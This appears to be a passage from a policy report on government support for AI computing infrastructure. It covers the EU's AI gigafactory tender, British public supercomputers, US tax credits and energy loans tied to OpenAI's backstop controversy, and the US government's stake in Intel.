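In December 2025 the European Investment Bank, which the EU's member states own, agreed with the Commission to advise prospective bidders and consider lending to their projects. Such a loan would count toward the builders' own financing. The bank cannot yet lend to a winning project because no winners have been chosen.

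### What the EU would buy

The EU and participating countries pay for supercomputers through the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), a body in Luxembourg. According to EUbusiness, a 2024 amendment to its 2021 founding regulation allowed it to support AI factories, which are public computing centres, and a second amendment, proposed in July 2025, added the larger gigafactories. The second took effect in January 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost* lists 18 member states that have agreed to buy computing time jointly with EuroHPC, including France, Germany, Italy and Spain.

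The competition offers contracts for four medium and three large sites. EuroHPC measures their size in *H100 equivalents*, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (a model introduced in 2022) that would give the same performance. A large site must open with at least 40,000 and later reach at least 100,000. The EU would buy €200 million of computing time from each large site in the first phase and up to €800 million in the second. A medium site must open with at least 25,000 and later reach at least 75,000, and the EU would buy €100 million of computing time in the first phase and up to €400 million in the second. National governments must at least match the EU's contribution.

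The EU's purchases also cannot exceed 17% of what the consortium spends on computing equipment. To receive the full €1 billion, a large site would need €5.9 billion of equipment, but EuroHPC JU estimates that an entire gigafactory will cost €4–5 billion or more. If equipment makes up 68% of the cost, as in Epoch AI's $44 billion estimate for a one-gigawatt data centre, a €5 billion site could sell the EU at most €578 million of computing time. If national purchases matched the EU's, public support would reach 23% of the total cost. Unless consortia build much larger sites than EuroHPC expects, the EU will not need its full €5 billion.

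Payments begin when the site opens and continue for five years. The consortium therefore has to finance construction itself, although it can show lenders a contract with a dependable customer. At a 12% cost of capital, five equal yearly payments totalling €200 million are worth about €144 million on opening day. Before the call, EuroHPC JU said in answers to bidders' questions that it planned to let consortia choose upfront payment instead.

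In return, public buyers get processing time, and the amount depends on the price. If an hour on one H100 costs €2, the €400 million of EU and national money for the first phase of a large site would buy 200 million hours. That is enough to run about 4,600 chips for five years, or 11% of the site's minimum. About 60% of the public time would go to development platforms on which researchers and programmers can train models. The rest would go to ready-made AI services, intended mainly for public administrations and small firms.

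That is a useful amount for a European developer. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million hours on chips similar to the H100, not counting earlier experiments. The development share at one large site could handle such a run in about six weeks if officials gave all of it to one user. However, the consortium only has to make its best efforts to provide a single block of chips for a job that large.

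### The state of the competition

EuroHPC opened the competition on 30 July 2026, more than half a year late, and set a deadline of 12 November. In October it moved the deadline to 3 December after receiving no bids, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The lack of bids three weeks before the deadline is weak evidence about demand, since bidders for large contracts often wait until the last days. The later postponements suggest more serious difficulties. EuroHPC moved the deadline for medium sites to 4 February 2027 so that governments could finish their budgets, according to its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). ECO's *Futura gigafábrica de IA recebe autorização para ligação à rede elétrica* (2026) reports that on 25 November EuroHPC moved the deadline for large sites again,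 to 30 December.

Several consortia are preparing bids. TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance* describes a Nordic and Baltic group with sites in four countries and another group that includes the French telecoms companies Orange and Iliad. Portugal's government has promised its candidate a grid connection of up to 260 megavolt-amperes if it wins, and is negotiating a joint bid with Spain. The Commission still plans to choose winners in early 2027, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*. The winning sites then have up to 18 months to open, so some may not do so until late 2028.

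The "private" part of the budget can include a lot of public money, as it does in Spain's bid. The Spanish government approved €719 million for the consortium, according to the ministry's *El Gobierno aprueba una inversión de 719 millones de euros* (2026). La Moncloa's *The President calls for public-private partnership* (2026) puts the state technology company's stake at 47.99% and the Catalan government's at 1%. Telefónica, the builder ACS and Banco Santander hold 15.67% each. Spain would also pay EuroHPC €300 million for services, which would make the state both the largest shareholder and a customer. If every shareholder pays the same price per share, they will contribute about €1.5 billion in total, and the consortium would have to find most of the planned €5 billion elsewhere.

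### Britain's supercomputers and its investment unit

Britain's main public AI computer is Isambard-AI in Bristol, which opened fully in July 2025. It cost the government £225 million and has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each roughly comparable to an H100. Together with machines in Cambridge, it forms the AI Research Resource, which academics and small companies can apply to use for free. The AI Security Institute, a government body that also gives grants for safety research, uses Isambard-AI too. The state generally takes no share in what users produce, so its return is the research itself.

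The government has promised to make the resource twenty times as powerful by 2030. A system twenty times the size of Isambard-AI would have about 109,000 chips of the same kind, roughly as many as one large gigafactory.

British researchers have reason to be cautious about such promises. In 2023 the Conservative government chose Edinburgh for an £800 million supercomputer, meant to be the country's first to perform a billion billion calculations a second. The new Labour government cancelled it in August 2024, along with £500 million for the AI Research Resource, and said its predecessors had announced the projects without setting the money aside. The University of Edinburgh had already spent £31 million on a building for the machine. In June 2025 the government promised up to £750 million for a new supercomputer there. The second phase of the EU's gigafactories carries a similar risk, because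 it depends on a budget that governments have not yet agreed.

The Sovereign AI Unit, created in 2025 with up to £500 million, backs British AI companies and research projects. Its chair, James Wise, comes from the venture capital firm Balderton, and the state receives shares in return for some of the money. An early project, OpenBind, received £8 million to produce data on how drugs attach to proteins. The unit could make a difference to a company with 20 employees, but its whole budget would pay for only about six days of Anthropic's compute at the third-quarter 2026 rate.

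### One site in Catalonia and one in Texas

Spain wants to build its gigafactory at Móra la Nova, a small town on the Ebro. Diari Catalunya's *Móra la Nova aims to be an Artificial Intelligence hub* reports a plan for 100,000 latest-generation processors and a €5 billion investment. Regional officials hope to start building in the second quarter of 2027 and open by the end of 2028, according to Diari Catalunya's *Móra la Nova AI Gigafactory*.

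An American comparison is the data centre at Abilene, Texas, which the developer Crusoe designed for Oracle to rent to OpenAI. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that Oracle would spend about $40 billion on some 400,000 Nvidia GB200 chips for the site. Each chip has about 2.5 times the performance of an H100.

| | Móra la Nova, full size | Abilene, full size |
|---|---|---|
| H100 equivalents | 100,000 (minimum for a large site) | About 1 million |
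| Power | 150 megawatts (minimum for a large site) | About 1,200 megawatts |
| Cost | Up to €5 billion | About $53 billion, at Epoch AI's 2026 estimate per gigawatt |

The Spanish figure of 100,000 processors is probably in H100 equivalents. At Oracle's reported price of about $100,000 per chip, 100,000 of the newer chips would cost $10 billion, far more than the budget for the whole site. About 40,000 of them would meet the minimum and cost $4 billion.

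Abilene would therefore have about ten times the computing power of the Spanish site. At their minimum sizes, all seven finished gigafactories would together provide 600,000 H100 equivalents, well below Abilene alone. The firm public money, €1 billion from the EU and a matching €1 billion from governments, is spread over five years and would pay for about four days of Anthropic's compute each year.

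Public money on this scale is very unlikely to speed up the leading developers. While chips remain scarce, it will partly move research to Europe rather than increase the world total. The effect within Europe could be much larger. The most powerful existing AI factory, the JUPITER supercomputer in Germany, has about 24,000 H100 equivalents, and scientists share it with many other users.

### Who would rent the rest?

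Public buyers would take only a small part of each site, so the consortia need other customers, and bidders doubt they will find enough. Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill* cites industry experts who say that very few companies want to rent computers to train their own models. Deutsche Telekom is considering a bid but remains wary of the economics, according to TelecomTV.

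Some of the experts' complaints go too far. They object to a rule that splits computing time equally between training models and using them, when actual demand is closer to 30% training and 70% use. But EuroHPC's split applies only to the time public bodies buy, and it separates development platforms from finished services. A consortium can sell the rest for any mix of training and use. Rising compute rents in 2026 also make it hard to believe that a working site would stand empty.

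The easiest customers for a gigafactory to find may be American. EuroHPC allows global cloud companies to rent capacity as *anchor customers*, whose long contracts help a site get started. Their services are exempt from most of the rules that keep a gigafactory's data under European control, although the site must still screen the final users. A consortium could rent its capacity to these companies and satisfy its lenders without doing much for European developers. EuroHPC says such customers make the sites viable early on, and it requires bidders to explain how they will later bring in more European users.

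The hardware also limits independence, because the chips will still be American, as Stan (2026) pointed out at the launch in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure them. Consortia must plan to run European-controlled software within four years of opening, but European chips are optional. ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories* reports that supporters hope a large, predictable buyer will encourage companies to design processors in Europe. Until that happens, an American export ban could stop gigafactories from buying the next generation of chips, though they could still protect their users' data from foreign courts, and nobody could easily remove the chips they had already installed.

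### Slow money and projects that would go ahead anyway

The Commission blames the delays on the number of parties involved. Its technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, called the November postponement very regrettable but said governments had asked for more time to arrange financing and contracts, according to ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026). She said the Commission had expected four or five interested groups in 2025 but received 77 proposals. Those proposals were informal and committed nobody to invest, so they are weaker evidence of demand than a single binding bid would be.

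The European Court of Auditors has criticised earlier programmes with the same structure. In 2024 it found that the Commission had coordinated AI investment poorly with member states and lacked a good way to track results. A year later it judged the EU very unlikely to reach its target of a 20% share of the world microchip market by 2030, partly because the Commission controlled only about 5% of the expected funding. The EU's firm contribution to gigafactories is even smaller, at about 3% of the €30 billion.

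Defenders say the public share is small by design. The EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform describes the public purchases as an anchor for much larger private investment. In at least one case, it is doubtful that the investment depends on EU money. České Radiokomunikace, a Czech telecoms company, wants to turn a data centre near Prague into a gigafactory, but it is already building the site, and e15 reports that it will open even if the bid fails. A contract might make the site larger or reserve time there for Czech universities, but it would be wrong to count the whole investment as a result of EU money.

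## American tax credits, loans and guarantees for AI infrastructure

OpenAI asked the US government to help with the cost of building data centres, whereas the EU offers to buy computing time once they have opened. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, made the request in a letter on 27 October 2025 to Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office. Within two weeks the letter had become part of a public argument over whether AI companies wanted taxpayers to insure them.

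### What OpenAI asked for

The CHIPS Act of 2022 created the Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit to bring chip production back to the United States. The credit is worth 35% of the cost of a chip plant or a factory for chipmaking equipment, and companies that owe too little tax to use it all can take it in cash. Lehane (2025) urged the White House to work with Congress to extend the credit to the chip supply chain, grid components such as transformers, "AI server production" and "AI data centers".

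Data centres would have been by far the most expensive addition. OpenAI's Stargate building programme alone had more than $400 billion of planned investment over three years. If all of it had qualified, the credit would have cost about $140 billion. The CHIPS Act set aside $39 billion for grants and $75 billion for loans and guarantees, according to TipRanks' *OpenAI's Altman says doesn't have, want government guarantees for data centers*.

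Lehane's request for other kinds of finance was narrower. He proposed "grants, cost-sharing agreements, loans, or loan guarantees" for manufacturers, naming copper, aluminium, electrical steel, rare earths, materials for chips and grid equipment. He suggested paying for this through the Energy Department's loan office and the Defense Production Act, which lets the government finance production needed for national defence. He also wanted federal loans for transmission lines. He did not ask the government to guarantee the debt of OpenAI or of any data centre.

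### The "backstop" dispute

Nine days later OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, went further at a Wall Street Journal conference. She wanted government to provide "the backstop, the guarantee that allows the financing to happen", according to the transcript in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI Sarah Friar sparks firestorm in suggesting federal government “backstop”* (2025). When the interviewer asked whether she meant a federal backstop for chip investment, she answered "Exactly".

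Friar expected a guarantee to lower the interest rate and raise the *loan-to-value ratio*, the share of the purchase price that lenders will cover. The higher ratio may matter more. A company with $10 billion of its own money can buy $25 billion of chips if lenders cover 60% of the price, and $50 billion if they cover 80%. A guarantee could therefore double the purchase even if the interest rate stayed the same.

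Friar soon withdrew the remark. She wrote that the word "backstop" had "muddied the point", according to Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted the next day that "we do not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI datacenters". CiOL's *Let the market decide* (2025) describes two exceptions he made. OpenAI had discussed guarantees for American chip plants, and he thought governments might build and own computing capacity for their own use and keep the gains.

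David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, wrote the same day that "There will be no federal bailout for AI." He added that if one of the country's five or more major developers failed, others would replace it. The government would concentrate on permits and power generation, according to Dataconomy's *Altman rejects idea of federal bailout after CFO floats backstop proposal* (2025). His statement did not rule out tax credits or loans to power companies.

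Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the banking committee, wrote to Sacks and Kratsios on 18 November 2025 and to Altman on 28 January 2026. She correctly said that OpenAI wanted the chip credit for data centres. In her November letter (Senate Banking Committee, 2025), she also claimed that OpenAI wanted Defense Production Act money that could prop up its own data centres. Lehane had proposed the money for suppliers of metals and grid parts, so OpenAI would have gained only indirectly. In her second letter, Warren (2026) described his proposal more accurately.

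That letter also quotes a March 2025 submission in which OpenAI sought "tax credits, loans, and other vehicles" for companies building AI infrastructure, wording broad enough to cover data centres. Altman's denial is therefore consistent with the October letter but contradicts Friar. It concerned guarantees, not tax credits or other loans. He made the same distinction in a later post, reported by Telecomlive's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on loan guarantee controversy*, and stood by the request for help with domestic manufacturing.

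Warren's most serious suspicion was that OpenAI was deliberately tying itself to the wider economy so that the government would have to save it. None of these documents contains a request for a rescue, and Altman wrote that OpenAI should fail if it could not fix its own mistakes. Warren also estimated that revenue could fall up to $300 billion short of the company's $1.4 trillion in spending commitments. That estimate could be too high because it omits $90 billion of revenue that OpenAI forecast for 2026 and 2027, or too low because it ignores staff and all other costs outside those commitments.

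### Tax write-offs and state exemptions

Data-centre owners already had another tax benefit when Lehane wrote. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the federal tax law of July 2025, lets companies deduct the full cost of new equipment in the year they start using it. The ordinary schedule spreads the deduction for servers over six tax years. The total deduction is the same, but companies get the tax savings sooner.

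Suppose a profitable company buys $10 billion of chips and pays tax at 21%. Under the new write-off rule, it saves $2.1 billion in the first year and nothing afterwards. Under the ordinary schedule, it would save $420 million in the first year and the rest later. If its cost of capital is 12%, having the money early is worth about $360 million, or 3.6% of the price. A 35% credit would be worth $3.5 billion, which explains why OpenAI wanted the credit even though the write-off already existed.

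The same law again lets companies immediately deduct the cost of research done in the United States. Since 2022, they had been required to spread that deduction over five years. At the same tax rate and cost of capital, the change is worth about 5% of what a profitable company spends on this research. Companies must still spread the cost of foreign research over fifteen years, which gives them a reason to do research in the United States. A company that makes losses can only carry the deductions forward. If a developer rents its chips, the owner of the chips claims the write-off.

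Neither write-off is specific to AI. A farmer who buys a tractor can also use the equipment rule, although AI companies and their suppliers now place some of the country's largest equipment orders. The 2025 law also raised the chip-plant credit from 25% to 35%, but only for projects that begin construction by the end of 2026.

In 2025, the research group Good Jobs First counted at least 36 states that exempted data centres from sales tax on equipment such as servers. At the 6% rate charged in Northern Virginia, the exemption saves $600 million on $10 billion of servers, more than the federal write-off is worth in the example above. The owner has to replace the servers every few years and saves the tax again each time.

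Virginia's sales tax exemption for data centers cost the state $928 million in the 2023 fiscal year, according to its legislative auditors. In 2019 they estimated that 90% of the investment by companies using the exemption would not have come to Virginia without it. That is plausible for one state, because a company can build in Maryland or North Carolina instead. The estimate can't be applied to the whole country, because one state's gain is often another's loss. Defenders of the exemptions argue that states should not tax business equipment at all, and most states already exempt factory machinery. Some legislatures are now reconsidering the exemptions.

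### Federal loans for power stations and grids

The Energy Department's loan office, renamed the Office of Energy Dominance Financing, is the main source of federal credit for AI's electricity supply. Its website, *Office of Energy Dominance Financing*, lists helping to "win the AI race" among its purposes. The office's most active programme can lend up to $250 billion. According to the Compute Law Blog, AI data-centre developers usually do not borrow from it themselves. Utilities borrow to build plants and lines that serve data centres and other customers. Developers that build their own power plants can also apply. Marshall (2025), in *Rick Perry-led company eyes DOE loan for massive AI project*, reports that Fermi America was seeking such loans for a huge AI campus in Texas with gas and nuclear plants.

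The 2025 tax law widened the programme. Projects no longer have to reduce pollution, and coal, oil and gas generation can qualify, according to Latitude Media's *DOE's second energy dominance loan was reworked to embrace coal*. By late October 2026 the office had completed ten loans under President Trump. The largest completed loans and conditional offers connected with electricity supply include these:

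| Date | Borrower | Amount | Status | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Constellation | $1 billion | Completed | Restart of a Pennsylvania reactor |
| February 2026 | Two Southern Company utilities | $26.5 billion | Completed | Power plants, batteries and lines in Georgia and Alabama |
| June 2026 | Sponsors of five nuclear projects | $17.5 billion | Conditional | Early orders of parts for ten large reactors |
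| July 2026 | AEP Texas | $3.26 billion | Completed | Transmission lines |
| October 2026 | Constellation | $5 billion | Conditional | More output from existing reactors |
| October 2026 | Alliant Energy | $5.1 billion | Completed | Gas plants and batteries in Iowa and Wisconsin |

The Southern loans are the largest in the Energy Department's history. They run for about 30 years, and the utilities can draw the money until September 2033, according to Power Magazine. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) calls them loan guarantees, which is also accurate because the Treasury's Federal Financing Bank lends the money and the Energy Department guarantees repayment. No private lender has money at risk, so the department has to judge the borrowers on its own.

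The Energy Department expects the loans to save Southern more than $300 million a year in interest once it has drawn all the money, according to the Washington Examiner's *DOE gives $26.5 billion loan, largest ever, for energy projects*. That is equivalent to cutting the interest rate on the $26.5 billion by about 1.1 percentage points. If Southern would otherwise have borrowed at 6% for 30 years, its yearly payment falls by about 12%. The same cut would lower the payment on a five-year chip loan by only 3%.

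Customers should receive most of Southern's saving, because state regulators set its prices. The effect on a data centre is small, because electricity is about 7% of its yearly cost, so even a 10% cut in its power bill would reduce that cost by less than 1%. The loans can help AI more by bringing plants and lines into service earlier. The Department of Energy (2026) says its nuclear supply-chain loans could bring ten reactors forward by up to three years. That would still be too late for the data centres planned for the next few years.

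Many of these projects might have gone ahead anyway. The Department of Energy's *Title 17 Energy Financing Program Overview* (2026) says the loan office offers capital that private lenders "cannot or will not provide". An untested reactor design fits that description better than a gas plant owned by an established utility. *US DOE approves $5.1bn loan to Alliant Energy for power projects*, published by NS Energy, notes that gas projects have typically found conventional finance. Alliant's package began as a conditional $3 billion offer under President Biden and grew after the rules changed.

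Constellation's reactors raise the same doubt. Microsoft had agreed to buy power from the Pennsylvania plant for 20 years, and Constellation announced the restart more than a year before it got the loan. EnergyTech's *$1B DOE Loan Aids Restart of Retired Three Mile Island Nuclear Unit* values the Microsoft deal at close to $27 billion. For the second loan, Google and Amazon had already signed contracts supporting about 1,080 of the 1,100 megawatts that the department hopes to finance, according to The Vanguard USA's *DOE offers Constellation up to $5B for nuclear uprates*. Constellation's chief executive says that the loan can help the company "move faster and go further", but the company has not made a final decision on every reactor. If he is right, the loan speeds up the work somewhat, but far less than 1,100 megawatts would not have been added otherwise.

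Politics may explain part of the lending. Denning (2026), in *This $26.5 Billion Power Loan Is About Elections*, notes that Georgia is a swing state where many data centres are being built and voters are angry about electricity bills. A loan that holds down bills makes people more willing to accept data centres nearby. That could help AI companies more than slightly cheaper power does, because local opposition can stop a data centre from being built.

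### Japanese money and the Genesis Mission

Japan's government also supports American power projects. In a 2025 trade agreement, it agreed to put $550 billion into projects in the United States in return for lower tariffs. Two state bodies, the Japan Bank for International Cooperation and the export insurer NEXI, supply most of the support as loans and guarantees. Japan's negotiator said only 1–2% would be equity. The American president chooses the projects. The two countries share the proceeds equally until Japan has received an agreed amount, and then 90% goes to the United States.

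In February 2026 the governments announced that one of the first projects would be a gas-fired power station in southern Ohio, with a planned capacity of 9.2 gigawatts and a cost of about $33 billion. SB Energy, a developer backed by the Japanese investor SoftBank, is leading the project. *Who Pays First* (Perera, 2026) reports that SB Energy is also building a campus for OpenAI in Pike County, also in southern Ohio, where Nvidia has offered private guarantees capped at $105 billion.

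The power station would cost about $3.6 billion per gigawatt, less than a tenth of what Epoch AI estimates for a data centre of the same capacity. Financing the electricity is therefore a fairly cheap way for a government to make much larger private investments possible. Japanese taxpayers carry much of the risk that the plant will lose money, even though American officials choose the project and American customers use the power.

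AI companies are also helping to fund a public programme, the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 to speed up science with AI, using the Energy Department's laboratories, supercomputers and data. According to iXBT's *OpenAI, Anthropic и AMD вложат более $1 млрд в научную программу Трампа*, OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip company AMD are contributing more than $1 billion between them, and officials were expected to add $100 million of federal money. A related platform, National Compute, offers researchers $100 million in computing credits and is meant to bring together two gigawatts of capacity by 2030.

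According to iXBT, the administration wants companies to pay most of the cost while it cuts federal research budgets. The companies may still benefit, since scientists will learn to use their products and bring them difficult problems to work on. If they contribute processing time instead of cash, the value of their contribution depends on the price they set for that time.

### What a guarantee costs

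The US government has not adopted Friar's proposal for federal guarantees on AI chips, but the cost can be estimated. Suppose a company borrows $10 billion for a data centre and the government guarantees 80% of the loan. Each year, if the company has not already defaulted, it has a 5% chance of doing so. After a default, creditors recover 40% of the loan by selling the chips and buildings. That leaves a $6 billion loss, of which the government pays 80%, or $4.8 billion.

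The chance that the company gets through five years is 0.95⁵, or 77.4%, so the chance of a default is 22.6%. The expected cost is 22.6% of $4.8 billion, or about $1.1 billion. It falls if the company repays part of the loan each year, because a later default then leaves less to cover:

| Year | Chance of default in that year | Expected cost if nothing is repaid early | Expected cost if a fifth is repaid each year |
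|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00% | $240 million | $240 million |
| 2 | 4.75% | $228 million | $182 million |
| 3 | 4.51% | $217 million | $130 million |
| 4 | 4.29% | $206 million | $82 million |
| 5 | 4.07% | $195 million | $39 million |
| Total | 22.62% | $1.09 billion | $0.67 billion |

Because any payment would be several years away, discounting at 4% a year reduces the expected cost from $1.09 billion to $0.97 billion in today's money. If the government agreed to cover the first $8 billion of losses, instead of 80% of every dollar lost, it would bear the whole $6 billion loss, and the expected cost before discounting would rise to $1.36 billion.

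Under the Federal Credit Reform Act of 1990, federal agencies estimate the cost of a loan or guarantee by forecasting the payments and fees, then discounting them at the interest rate on government debt. Congress has to provide money only for the expected loss, or nothing if the borrower pays for that loss. The Energy Department separately charges a facility fee of 0.6% on the first $1 billion and 0.1% on the rest, which comes to $15 million on a $10 billion loan.

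The method leaves out the price of risk. In the example, the government loses on average 3% of the guaranteed amount for each year the loan survives. A private guarantor would charge more than 3%, because defaults tend to come during slumps, when its other investments are also losing money. If it charged 5% a year, the guarantee would cost $1.8 billion over five years, before discounting, and the borrower would receive a subsidy of about $0.7 billion that never appeared in the budget. The Congressional Budget Office publishes *fair-value* estimates that include the price of risk. Defenders of the official method reply that the government can spread losses across all taxpayers, and that a budget should record only the cash the government expects to pay.

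AI loans would make this omission more serious because they could all fail together. Ten guarantees like the one above have an expected cost of $11 billion, but if demand for AI collapsed and all ten borrowers defaulted, the government would owe $48 billion. That figure assumes creditors recover 40% of the debt, which is optimistic because ten owners would be selling the same chips at once. If officials have underestimated the losses, the law provides the extra money without a new vote in Congress.

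### Tesla and Solyndra

Two earlier Energy Department loans show how unequal the government's gains and losses can be. In 2009 the department guaranteed a $535 million loan to Solyndra, a California company that made solar panels from glass tubes. Ordinary panels quickly became much cheaper, Solyndra went bankrupt in 2011, and the government lost about half a billion dollars. In 2010 Tesla borrowed $465 million from the department to develop its Model S and build it in California. It repaid the loan in 2013, nine years early.

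The government earned only modest interest on its loan to Tesla. It also held rights to buy about three million Tesla shares at $7.54 each, which would have been worth roughly $250 million when Tesla repaid, but the contract cancelled them because Tesla repaid early. Tesla's shareholders kept almost all the gain, and the interest from one such success could not cover a loss like the one on Solyndra.

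By the department's own count, the loan office has lost about 3% of the money paid out across its whole portfolio, so those two companies are not typical. The guarantee in the example would lose 13.6% of the amount covered, because its borrower is much riskier than a typical utility. As with Solyndra, newer and cheaper technology may also destroy the value of an AI data centre's equipment before the centre repays its debt.

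*Energy Dominance Financing 101*, by ClearPath, which supports the programme, describes another benefit. Once the department's engineers have examined a new technology, private lenders are sometimes confident enough to finance it, and the applicant turns down the federal offer. That help costs taxpayers very little, but it would be worth less to a company buying standard Nvidia chips, which lenders already understand.

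### Who gains from the support

Lehane argued for public help mainly by pointing to competition with China. He wrote that China added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024 and the United States 51, and proposed that the United States set a target of adding 100 gigawatts a year. The comparison exaggerates the difference in usable electricity, because more than 350 gigawatts of the Chinese additions were solar and wind, which produce well below full capacity most of the time. China's new plants also serve factories and homes. Still, a country that can connect a large data centre quickly has an advantage, and AI companies cannot build interstate power lines without government approval.

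His case is strongest for suppliers of scarce equipment. He wrote that lead times for some grid components exceed two years. A transformer manufacturer may hesitate to build a second factory if it fears that orders will collapse before the factory has paid for itself. A public guarantee shares that risk, and the additional transformers can serve hospitals and housing if AI demand falls short. Subsidizing transformer buyers does much less, because they then compete with more money for the same output. Gas turbines are also scarce, so a publicly financed power station may just take turbines that another project would have received.

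Supporters also expect wider economic benefits. OpenAI, which has an obvious interest in the result, claims that the first $1 trillion of AI infrastructure could add more than 5% to economic output over three years. Even if that is right, the estimate covers the benefit of all the investment, not just the part that a tax credit would add. With a 35% credit, if one data centre in five were built because of it, taxpayers would pay $1.75 for every extra dollar of investment.

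Opponents on the left and the right object to taxpayers sharing the losses while private companies keep the gains. Warren accepts that credits and guarantees can support important industries, but she contrasts OpenAI's requests with its stock awards, which average $1.5 million per employee. Horowitz, in *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem*, argues from the right that national security cannot justify bailing out every company that borrowed too much. Both fear that AI companies will take on so much debt that the government feels obliged to rescue them.

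In *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer use the term *covert bailout* for help that comes through looser rules, tax relief or protection from competitors. Their main example is a permitting bill that the Senate passed in November 2026, though they acknowledge that it contains no explicit rescue for AI companies. Their definition is too broad to separate a rescue from ordinary industrial policy, because a faster permit helps a healthy company as much as a failing one. But they are right that such help is harder to measure than a loan, since no agency has to estimate its budget cost.

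Warren also asked Altman whether OpenAI would share its gains with taxpayers if it received public support. A lender can secure this in advance by offering cheaper credit in exchange for shares, or for rights to buy shares that remain valid even if the loan is repaid early. The federal government did something similar in August 2025, when it converted grants it had promised to the chipmaker Intel into shares in the company.

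## Governments as shareholders of AI and chip companies

In 2024 the Biden administration awarded Intel grants of nearly $8 billion for chip plants in four states and about $3 billion for Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for the military and intelligence agencies. Intel had received $2.2 billion by June 2025. That August it agreed to give the Commerce Department a 9.9% stake, and the department agreed to release the rest of the grant money.

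Intel matters to AI because it is the main American company still trying to make the most advanced chips in its own plants, though it makes few of the chips that train frontier models. Nvidia and other designers rely largely on TSMC in Taiwan. Intel lost $19 billion in 2024, and its new chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, was slowing construction of a plant in Ohio.

### From grants to shares

Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) on the agreement divides the deal into two parts:

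| Source of the money | Amount | Shares | Price per share | When the government receives the shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining factory grants | $5.695bn | 274.6 million | $20.74 | At closing, on 27 August 2025 |
| Secure Enclave | $3.175bn | 158.7 million | $20.00 | As Intel receives each payment |
| Total | $8.870bn | 433.3 million | $20.47 | |

Intel's shares closed at $24.80 on the day of the agreement, so Fortune (2025) put the government's immediate paper gain at $1.9 billion. Including the $2.2 billion Intel had already received, which that calculation leaves out, taxpayers had provided about $11.1 billion, or $25.55 a share, slightly more than the market price. President Trump said the United States had paid nothing, which is true only if one doesn't count money the government had already promised.

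Intel also gave the department warrants to buy another 240.5 million shares at a fixed price of $20 each. The department can use them only if Intel's stake in its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies, falls below 51% within five years. This makes it expensive for Intel to sell the business. If Intel had done so in late July 2026, when its share price was about $97, the government could have paid $4.8 billion for shares worth $23 billion, at the expense of the other shareholders.

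The US government's shares in Intel are ordinary shares, but the Commerce Department must vote them as Intel's board recommends, except on a few matters such as a proposal that would damage Intel's relationship with the government. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and some early press reports incorrectly described the shares as non-voting. OPB's *Intel agrees to give US government $8.9B stake in its company* (2025) quotes Intel's statement that the government would have no board seat and no information rights.

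In return, the government gave up most of the conditions on the factory grants. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) on the closing of the deal shows that Intel no longer has to reach construction milestones, share unusually high cash flow from the new plants, or follow workforce rules beyond those in ordinary law. It still cannot spend the grants on dividends or share buybacks, and it faces limits on expanding production in certain foreign countries.

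Intel therefore received no new money, only faster payment with fewer conditions. If the $5.695 billion would otherwise have arrived two years later, and Intel's cost of capital was 10%, early payment was worth about $1 billion. At closing, Intel issued shares worth $6.8 billion. Faster payment alone does not justify issuing that much stock, but Intel may have doubted that the money would ever come. Trump had called for an end to the CHIPS Act, which funded the grants, and Lutnick had signalled that he might withhold payments. Intel was also at risk of missing its milestones.

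The government's stake in Intel was worth $42 billion by July 2026 (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes*). A higher share price can help a company more than a grant does. To raise $5 billion, Intel would have had to issue about 202 million shares at $24.80 each, but only 52 million at $97. Lincicome (2026), in *The Government’s Intel Bet Was Even Worse Than Expected*, cites an estimate by the Cato Institute, the libertarian think tank where he works, that Intel's market value would have been $268 billion lower if it had only kept pace with the semiconductor industry. He accepts that Tan's recovery plan explains some of the difference, but attributes much of it to investors' belief that Washington will favour Intel. The shares fell by almost 40% between June and August 2026.

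### Consent and legal authority

The CHIPS Act neither allows nor forbids the government to take shares. Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* explains that the Commerce Department can rely on a broad power to enter contracts and "other transactions" on terms it considers appropriate. Lawfare calls this reading expansive but not implausible. In 2022, Senators Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren proposed making shares or warrants compulsory, but the Senate did not adopt their amendment.

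The Biden administration decided against taking shares partly because most chipmakers would probably have refused the grants and continued to manufacture in Asia. Instead, it required companies with grants above $150 million to share profits that exceeded their forecasts. Intel was in a weaker position in 2025, when it needed cash and Trump was publicly calling for its CEO, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his investments in Chinese companies.

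Lawfare predicted that companies that agreed to such deals would be unlikely to challenge them in court. An Intel shareholder, Paisner, challenged Intel's deal instead. In his *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint* (2026), he argues that no law authorises the government's stake and that Intel received nothing meaningful in exchange. He also objects that the voting agreement gave directors control over 9.9% of the votes in their own elections. Bloomberg Law's *Intel’s Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department moved the case from a Delaware state court to a federal one in April 2026.

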